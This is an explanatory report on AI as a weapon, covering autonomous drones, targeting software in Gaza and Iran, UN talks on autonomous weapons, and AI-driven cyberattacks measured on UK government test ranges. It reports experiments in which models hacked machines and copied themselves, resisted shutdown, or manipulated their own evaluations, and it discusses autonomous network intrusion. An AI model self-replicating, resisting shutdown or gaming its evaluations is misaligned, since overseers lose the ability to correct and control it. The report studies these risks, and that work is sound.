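# AI as a weapon: how it could create or deliver destructive power, and why it is hard to contain

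## What does it mean to call AI a weapon?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises objects, writes text, plans a series of actions or does other work that would otherwise require human judgement. Calling it a weapon can mean several things, and which meaning applies determines what else an attacker needs and what a defender can still take away.

The first example is an explosive drone that uses AI to aim. Its operator launches it towards a stretch of road and lets go of the controls. Software on board picks out a vehicle in the camera picture and steers the drone into it, and the explosive does the damage.

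Someone who wants to hurt people might ask a chatbot how to plan an attack, why the last attempt failed, or how to word an email that will trick an employee into giving up a password. The chatbot produces only text, but that text may help the attacker get further than they would have alone.

The last case is a laboratory test that Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published in May 2026. A program broke into a computer and installed a working copy of itself there, and the copy then attacked the next machine. The researchers had prepared the machines themselves and left a flaw in each one (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

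AI has a different role in each of these cases. In the drone, it helps deliver a weapon. The chatbot shows its role in production, which here includes planning and carrying out an attack as well as making a device. In the Palisade test, AI is the weapon itself, because without the model nothing remains that could do harm. Delivery still requires a drone and an explosive charge, and production still requires a person with money and materials, or at least a computer and a victim. A program that attacks by itself requires computers powerful enough to run it, and other people already have many of these running and connected to networks.

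These categories overlap. A model that writes an attack program for a criminal is helping with production. If the same model then runs the program, reads the result and picks the next machine, it has become the weapon itself, perhaps within the hour. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, judges in *Converging Risks* (2026) that AI mostly multiplies existing means of coercion and has not introduced wholly new forms of violence. That judgement fits delivery and production well. It fits the self-copying program less well, although self-copying software itself is decades old.

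### Models, weights and agents

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. Most current models are neural networks, in which many small calculating units pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts those strengths, using many examples, to improve the network's output. The strengths, called model weights, are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

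Inference means running a trained model to produce output. When a user types a question, for example, processors use the model's weights to compute an answer. This requires enough memory to hold the weights and processors fast enough for the arithmetic. The largest models run on racks of specialised chips in a data centre, while small ones run on a home computer.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy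 of a model does not include them.

A model alone only produces output, such as the code for a computer program. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. For example, an agent can write a program, run it, read the result and fix the code if it fails.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code or a technique that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. Malware is harmful software, and a worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. NotPetya, a worm that first spread in Ukraine in 2017, caused disruption far beyond its original target. It followed instructions that its makers had fixed in advance, but a worm containing a language model could, in principle, choose a different attack for each machine it reached.

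Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other tools they had. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to one group with the AI system and another without it. The group without it usually keeps ordinary internet access.

### What has to be in place before harm occurs

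National security analysts often write threat as intent times capability, and risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists uses both formulas but warns against taking either literally. For weapons, a slightly different division is more useful. Harm requires someone who intends it, the capability to cause it, access to the necessary materials or targets, and a failure of defence.

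Multiplying the factors is partly right, because if any one of them is zero, the result is zero however large the others are. If none is zero, improving the weakest factor can increase the result the most. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a group has an 80 per cent chance of working out a sound plan, a 1 per cent chance of obtaining the material it needs, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the defenders. Its overall chance is 0.4 per cent. An AI adviser that made the plan perfect would raise this to 0.5 per cent, while one that raised the chance of obtaining the material to 10 per cent would raise it to 4 per cent.

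Getting the material is the bottleneck here, the step that stops most people who try. AI matters when it removes a bottleneck, but only a little if another one remains. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge is therefore weak evidence of danger if lack of knowledge was never what held attackers back. Even modest help could be serious if it gets people past the step where they are stuck.

Real attackers and defenders change more than the arithmetic implies. Attackers adapt, and weaknesses change as defenders fix them. Intent may change too, since an attack that becomes easy can tempt people who would never have attempted a hard one. The frame therefore helps identify which factor a piece of evidence concerns, but it is a poor way to compute a probability of disaster.

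In the Palisade test, the researchers supplied the intent through an instruction and the access by naming the machines to attack. They also removed most of the defences, so the test mainly measured capability, which some of the models had. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the researchers' caution that outside the laboratory an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors, and that hardened defences would stop most attempts. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity who took no part in the work, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly", and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new copy would be very noticeable, as Futurism reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

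These objections about access and defence are good ones, but they don't change the finding about capability. It is also unclear how long they will hold, because O'Reilly's point about noise depends on the size of the file. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports a warning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that cheap and freely available models may be months away from spreading on their own across devices such as smart televisions and ovens. This is a company's forecast, not an observed event, but small models have smaller files, which could weaken O'Reilly's objection.

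### Built as a weapon, or usable as one

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. AI is dual-use to an unusual degree. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and one that finds software flaws for the people who repair them can find the same flaws for attackers. In computer security, the two uses involve almost the same steps. Companies pay experts to break into their networks to find weaknesses, a practice known as penetration testing, and only the owner's permission distinguishes this work from a crime. A model asked to help often cannot check whether the owner has given permission.

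Some AI is nevertheless built almost solely for attack, including target-recognition software in munitions and some criminal products. Underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to a press release on the AAP newswire about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A state can ban or seize such products without losing anything of value, but doing the same to a general model would also take it from the programmers, students and doctors who make up most of its users.

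The most common arrangement falls between the two and is a general model wrapped in attack software. The open-weight models in the Palisade test were general-purpose, and they became something like a weapon when the researchers added the agent software, an instruction and a target. The word "weapon" probably fits that whole assembly better than the weights alone, though this is not reassuring if the other parts are cheap and easy to make.

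Established legal and military terms fit a general-purpose AI model badly. The term "weapon of mass destruction" was first recorded in 1937, when Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, spoke of new weapons after the bombing of Guernica. No treaty defines it authoritatively, but most people use it to mean nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and many official lists add radiological ones. One provision of US law covers weapons or devices that can kill or seriously injure a significant number of people through toxic chemicals, disease organisms or radiation. A language model releases none of these, even if it explains them. The US military's definition also excludes the means of transporting or propelling a weapon if it can be separated from the weapon, so on a plain reading it would exclude a guidance program that someone could remove and install in another missile.

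American criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" much more broadly. Prosecutors used the term in charging the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose pressure-cooker devices killed three people. In 2006, jurors in Zacarias Moussaoui's trial over the September 11 attacks asked what the term covered, and the judge told them it included airplanes used as missiles. An airliner may be the nearest thing in that body of law to a general-purpose AI model, because it is a civilian object with widespread legitimate use that becomes a weapon through what someone does with it.

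The term "cyberweapon" fits AI better, but still not well enough. It usually means malware used for military, paramilitary or intelligence purposes, normally on behalf of a state and against a specific target. The standard example is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel launched against Iranian nuclear facilities. A general model is not malware, and its weights contain no target. Even an attack agent built around such a model would not meet the definition if a gang ran it for money. Some writers want to class the most destructive cyberweapons as weapons of mass destruction, while others reply that code cannot at present injure or kill people directly as efficiently as guns and bombs do. Either way, a rule that lists dangerous objects will tend to miss a file that most people would use harmlessly, so lawmakers will have to write about uses and effects as well.

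### Harm on instruction and harm without it

AI can also cause harm that no human intended. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, from malfunction, in which the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. They reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

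Whether anyone intended the harm is a separate question from the three roles. A self-steering drone can strike the wrong vehicle without anyone ordering it, and a person can deliberately release a self-copying program. Air and colleagues distinguish AI worms that people deploy from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. They also distinguish capability, whether a system can copy itself, from propensity, whether it tends to try. Propensity is the counterpart of a human attacker's intent, and the Palisade test did not measure it.

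One explanation for why an agent would do harm that nobody asked for is that very different goals share useful intermediate steps. An agent with almost any ambitious task will do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. Some experiments support this. In controlled demonstrations that the Federation of American Scientists reviews, models with broad goals and an opportunity to act against human instructions sometimes manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Air and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when the experimenters gave them access to a group of computers and put them under operational pressure.

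Critics answer that many such experiments use artificial settings and goals so explicit that they encourage the behaviour. They want researchers to distinguish showing that a model can act this way under particular conditions from showing that it is likely to do so in ordinary use. This is a fair demand, but it concerns how often the behaviour will occur, not whether models can produce it.

A developer can guard against malicious users by screening customers, monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse, and the police can arrest offenders. These measures don't help when the user is innocent and the agent pursues a legitimate goal by harmful means. That case calls for better training, tight limits on what the agent can access, and a person who is watching and able to stop it. Well-maintained software on the target machines helps in both cases.

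Much agent activity falls between the two. In some of the Palisade runs, the researchers set the goal but had not suggested the agent's method, which was to download the weights for its new copy from a public site instead of copying them from the machine it was on. When a user approves a goal without foreseeing the steps, checking the user's intentions will catch nothing, so the developer also has to restrict the steps the agent can take.

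## How does AI guide physical weapons?

An attacker has to find an object, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack it, and then strike it. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and AI can do part of the work at every stage. In the explosive drone described earlier, software took over after the operator let go of the controls. Other systems run on computers at a headquarters, far from any weapon, but still influence who gets killed.

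### What AI does at each stage

Finding targets is hard mostly because there is so much footage to search. A surveillance drone can film for hours and record almost nothing of military interest, and an army may have hundreds of drones in the air. A detection model, trained on many labelled pictures, checks every frame and marks shapes that resemble vehicles or gun positions. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch.

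Target-recognition software identifies an object by scoring it against each category on a list. An object might score 0.9 for "tank" and 0.05 for "tractor", and the software reports a tank if the "tank" score passes a threshold that someone has set. Lowering the threshold catches more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. The model learns what people and objects look like, but whether it is lawful to attack them also depends on what they are doing. A lorry carrying artillery shells is a lawful target, but the same lorry carrying flour to a village is not. Soldiers who are surrendering may not be attacked, although they wear the same uniform as those who are fighting.

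Tracking means linking an object in one frame to the same object in the next, and predicting where it will reappear after it passes behind a building. It is the least controversial stage, but an error here can misdirect the weapon even if the other stages work correctly. For example, if two similar cars cross paths and the software mistakes one for the other, the weapon follows the wrong car.

Choosing a target involves more than recognizing it, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Decision-support systems help by combining pictures, intercepted calls, location data and older intelligence into a list of proposed targets. Some also rank the targets, suggest a weapon for each, or estimate how many civilians are nearby. A person is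 then supposed to approve or reject each proposal.

Onboard guidance steers a weapon over the last stretch of its flight. Heat-seeking missiles have homed in on their targets since the 1950s, and a cheap camera and a small processor can now do something similar for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

Onboard guidance, target recognition and decision support raise different concerns. A drone with only onboard guidance attacks the vehicle its operator picked. Recognition software can run on a desktop computer and only draw boxes around objects in a video. A decision-support system does not control a weapon, but it can propose targets faster than people can examine them. Combining onboard guidance with target recognition produces an autonomous weapon if the software also chooses which of the recognised objects to attack.

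International negotiators have come close to agreeing on that definition. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the United Nations (UN) group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The definition does not depend on what a weapon looks like. An explainer by the Turkish broadcaster A News points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. For example, since around 1980, warships have carried automatic guns that use radar and fixed rules to detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

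### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link that carries video to its pilot and steering commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The link tends to fail close to the target, because defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect and because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot may fly the drone ten kilometres without trouble and then lose the picture in the last few hundred metres.

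Armies have tried several ways to keep drones working despite jamming. One is to change frequencies, which works until the jammer switches to the new one. Another is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that trails behind it, because a jammer cannot block a cable. Russia and Ukraine have both used many such drones, though the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag. A third is to have software on the drone steer it to a target that the pilot marked while the link still worked. Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, so some drones work out where they are by comparing the ground below with stored images.

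If a pilot picks the target and the drone only completes the flight, a person still chooses what to attack. But if jamming reaches far enough, the drone loses contact before the pilot has seen any target, and it must either return with its explosive unused or choose a target itself. Defenders who jam more widely to protect themselves may therefore push attackers towards weapons that people control less. Saving labour is another reason to give drones more autonomy, because one pilot can supervise many drones only if each needs little attention.

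### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The best-documented use of onboard guidance is in Ukraine, where manufacturers openly sell guidance modules and soldiers have described using them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. This is a field estimate, not a controlled comparison, and units probably use drones with and without autonomous navigation on different missions. Even half the gain would explain why armies want the technology. After its raid on Russian airbases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones had switched to AI when they lost their signal and continued along a pre-planned route.

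The evidence is much thinner for weapons that choose their own targets. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* cites Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, who pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), attributes similar claims to activists and adds that such systems have not been widely rolled out. These claims are hard to settle because outside observers can learn from a drone's wreck what it was able to do, but seldom which mode its operator had selected. In 2021, for example, a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it called lethal autonomous weapons, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the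 year before. The panel did not show that any particular strike had taken place without an operator, and nobody has shown this since.

In Gaza, the dispute is over AI that helps people choose targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which helps analysts produce targets such as buildings, and in late 2023 it publicised how quickly the system worked. Its account of a second system, Lavender, conflicts with that of some of its officers. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, often just to check that the person was male, and that the army knew roughly one in ten of the names was wrong. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly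 marked about 3,700 people.

The military answered that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software helped process information about people Israel might attack, but they disagree about how much the officers themselves decided. The officers spoke anonymously, and no outside body has published the system's records. However, their accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show that tired officers with long lists of targets followed it.

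The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made the American military's use of AI for decision support more visible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said publicly in March that his forces were using a variety of AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement confirms the use of AI and sets out a policy on human control. The Washington Post reported, from unnamed sources, that the Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude model, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon has not published records showing how long people spent on each proposal.

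On the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target data, since the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The inquiry, as reported, did not blame AI, though many commentators did. Outdated data can mislead a human planner as easily as it can mislead a model, but a system that turns data into target proposals faster leaves less time for anyone to notice the error.

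### Why most of the flagged vehicles may be civilian

A system can have a high accuracy rate and still be wrong about most of the things it flags. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 50 of them are military. A classifier, a model that sorts objects into categories, correctly flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,950 civilian ones. It will flag about 48 military vehicles and about 100 civilian ones, so only about a third of the flagged vehicles will be military.

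The cause is the base rate, the share of vehicles in the traffic that are military. Civilian vehicles are so numerous that the 1 per cent wrongly flagged outnumber the military vehicles correctly flagged. On a stretch of front line where half of 10,000 vehicles are military, the same classifier would flag 4,750 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so about 99 per cent of its flags would be right. An army that tests a classifier near the front and then uses it over a city will therefore get far more false alarms than the test suggested, even if the software recognises vehicles equally well in both places, which it may not.

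Human review can help a lot. A reviewer who rejected nine in ten of the wrong flags and kept all of the right ones would leave about 10 civilian vehicles among about 57 approved targets. People can notice things the classifier was never trained on, such as children climbing out of a van. They can also wait until the vehicle leaves a crowded street or ask for a second drone to take a closer look.

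One person who spends 20 seconds on each flag can review 147 flags in 49 minutes. At five minutes each, the same list takes more than 12 hours, and by then most of the vehicles will have gone. Unless a commander adds reviewers or accepts fewer strikes, the time per target shrinks until the reviewer does little more than press a button.

Some errors survive even a patient review. The reviewer never sees the two or three military vehicles that the classifier missed. A reviewer who sees only the blurred picture that misled the classifier may be misled too. Checking a proposal against the database it came from will also confirm any mistake in that database, as the reported findings on Minab suggest. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British jet and an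 American one as threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. The operators had only seconds to decide, and their training had encouraged them to rely on the system.

Knowing that a human made the decision is of little use unless we also know how long that person had, what they could see besides the AI's proposal, and how often reviewers in that post reject proposals. Armed forces could publish the rejection rate without revealing any targets, and it would be more informative than an assurance that someone is in the loop.

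### For and against autonomous weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a person cannot react to twenty missiles arriving at once. Hardly anyone objects to a ship's gun that shoots them down automatically. Supporters also argue that a drone that steers itself into one vehicle may do less damage than an artillery barrage at the same road junction, and that software doesn't panic, take revenge or fire out of fear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually comply with the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do.

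The precision argument conflates guidance with identification. Modern guidance is very good at hitting the chosen point, but choosing the right point can go wrong even with good software, as the base-rate example shows. If a bus is misidentified as a target, a perfectly guided weapon will hit it. Arkin's comparison with soldiers is fair in principle, but settling it would require error rates for soldiers and AI weapons under the same battlefield conditions, and no army has published these.

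Opponents of autonomous weapons worry most about unpredictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Smoke, snow, camouflage or a type of vehicle missing from the training pictures can all change the classifier's output, and an enemy will try to cause such changes on purpose. The danger grows with the area and time over which the weapon may search, so a system that looks for armed men in a town for six hours will meet more unexpected conditions than one that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship.

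Autonomous weapons also make it hard to hold anyone accountable when they attack the wrong person. A war crimes conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. If a drone attacks a farmer whom nobody chose as a target, the commander can say that the system had passed its tests, and the manufacturer can say that the commander chose where to use it. Governments that oppose new rules say existing law already covers this because commanders are responsible for the decision to activate a weapon and states are responsible for what their forces do. This is true, but holding a state responsible may bring compensation without putting anyone on trial. It is also hard to prove that a commander was reckless when the software's behaviour surprised its own makers.

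A News reports that the UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons. The worry is reasonable, because commercial drones and small processors are already on general sale. A treaty would do little to stop a militia from assembling its own weapons, but it could still help, because armed groups also get weapons from state arsenals and copy designs that states have tested and paid for.

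### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last reissued it on 25 January 2023. That version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited it by date. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves open what is appropriate for a given weapon. It does not ban weapons that kill without a human decision, though people often describe it that way.

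The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relies on testing and approval. Developers must show that a system performs as intended in realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some kinds are exempt, including systems that people supervise and that defend a base or a ship against incoming attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is a Pentagon policy and not a law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

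In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over contract wording about how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its usage policy applied to the model it supplied. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military work, including intelligence analysis and planning, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

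The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. The attack on Iran began the next day, with Claude reportedly still in use in Maven. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

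The Pentagon's general point has some merit. Elected governments, and the officers who answer to them, have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier's conditions. But its two statements are hard to reconcile. If it had no plans to let a language model control a weapon by itself, the clause hardly restricted it. And since the directive permits autonomous weapons after review, "any lawful use" includes them. For a model that only its developer can supply, the contract was therefore a stricter limit than anything in American policy. It was also fragile, because the Pentagon found another supplier within hours.

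### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed binding international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their expert group worked from a draft its chair proposed in 2024, according to a United Nations transcript. By the autumn of 2026, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next.

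Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Pope and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also wanted binding rules, and Guterres had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of the year. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It argued that experts had already clarified the main issues, and that further delay would let armies make the weapons part of their normal practice.

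ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house where fighters are sleeping would be off limits because it is military only through its use. The distinction matches the abilities of recognition software, which can recognize a tank by its appearance. A camera may not show whether a man in a field is a farmer, a fighter or a fighter trying to surrender.

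The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The Straits Times reported before the meeting that Washington considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding text. Britain, Germany and France preferred to negotiate an instrument first and decide its legal force later. Turkey had stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the experts' references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon. States may therefore accept the phrase "human judgment" but expect quite different things from it.

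The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other accounts give the word as "elaborate". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

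Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called this a significant achievement. In *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), Nakamitsu describes the path to a binding instrument as "still open". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Swiss press coverage reproduced by Ziegler (2026), is less positive, and campaigners called the mandate watered down. The parties now have a date and a text to work on. But decisions in 2028 will still require consensus, and the new mandate gives states that oppose binding rules no reason to change their minds.

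Supporters could instead go to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. When progress inside this convention stalled before, separate talks produced the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither, but the bans still made the weapons harder to defend in public and led many countries to destroy their stocks. Compliance would be harder to check for drones than for mines, which an inspector can count in a warehouse. A drone that needs a person's approval and one that does not may be the same machine with different software, so an army could switch from one to the other after inspectors leave.

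## How does AI change cyberattacks?

Most break-ins to an organisation's computers go through the same stages. The attackers first find out who works there and which machines they can reach from the internet. They get in with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an exploit against exposed software. The first computer they control rarely holds what they want, so they collect more passwords, gain administrator access and move from machine to machine. Once they reach something valuable, they steal it, encrypt it and demand a ransom, or shut it down.

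AI makes it faster and cheaper to search for a way in, because an agent can examine thousands of organisations in the time a person needs for a few. It also helps people with little skill write deceptive emails. A criminal who speaks no Dutch can now send a Dutch accountant a fluent message about an overdue invoice. Moving through a network after breaking in used to take the most expertise, because every network is different and the attacker has to choose each step based on what the last one revealed. Agents can now do much of this too. After a theft, a model can read through the stolen files and pick out the few worth selling.

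Attackers still get in mostly by old methods. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive email, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service.

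Lower costs can create new victims even if the attacks get no better. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that breaking into a small firm takes £2,000 worth of an expert's time, and that one attempt in twenty brings in a £20,000 ransom. The average return is £1,000, so the criminal loses money and will probably leave small firms alone. If an AI agent does the same work for £200 with the same success rate, each attempt makes an average profit of £800.

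### How an attack on a laboratory hurt patients

On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals and many family doctors in south-east London. The group used ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell.

The attack harmed patients by delaying tests and their results. Laboratory staff could still run some tests, but had to print the results and carry them to the wards. Hospitals could not match blood at the usual speed, so they relied on type O, which most patients can receive, and the health service appealed for more donors. The two hospital trusts worst affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during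 the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

No public evidence links AI to this attack, but it matters here because the attackers needed no weapon and probably wanted only money. The physical harm from a digital attack depends heavily on what the victim's computers are for and how well people can manage without them. The same ransomware in a furniture shop would have cost the owner some sales. An AI that makes ordinary ransomware cheaper can therefore endanger lives even without any medical knowledge. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

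### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how much of an intrusion an AI agent can carry out alone. It built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network for practice attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

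A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, because the results are consistent with true success rates of about 26 to 88 per cent for the newer Mythos Preview and about 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Long attacks are hard because one failure can end them. If each step succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing a 32-step attack would be *p*³². A 30 per cent chance of finishing requires *p* to be about 96.3 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance requires about 98.4 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can often retry one, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually gets stuck into one that usually finishes.

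AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It tests each model on exercises of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the later one.

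The estimate does not depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. The long exercises provide weaker evidence, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so they cannot show how much longer a task it could manage. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend, but that it cannot yet tell whether a faster trend has begun.

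### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones was a simulated network with a deliberately built-in route to full control and no defenders. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, security staff might notice the first clumsy attempt and disconnect the machine being used for the attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

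Some of these objections do not apply to a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company with stronger security and no planted attack route. The models had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems without hints from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months building and preparing the network, and that the models beat it the first time the institute used it.

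Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for the newer Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could afford many failed runs.

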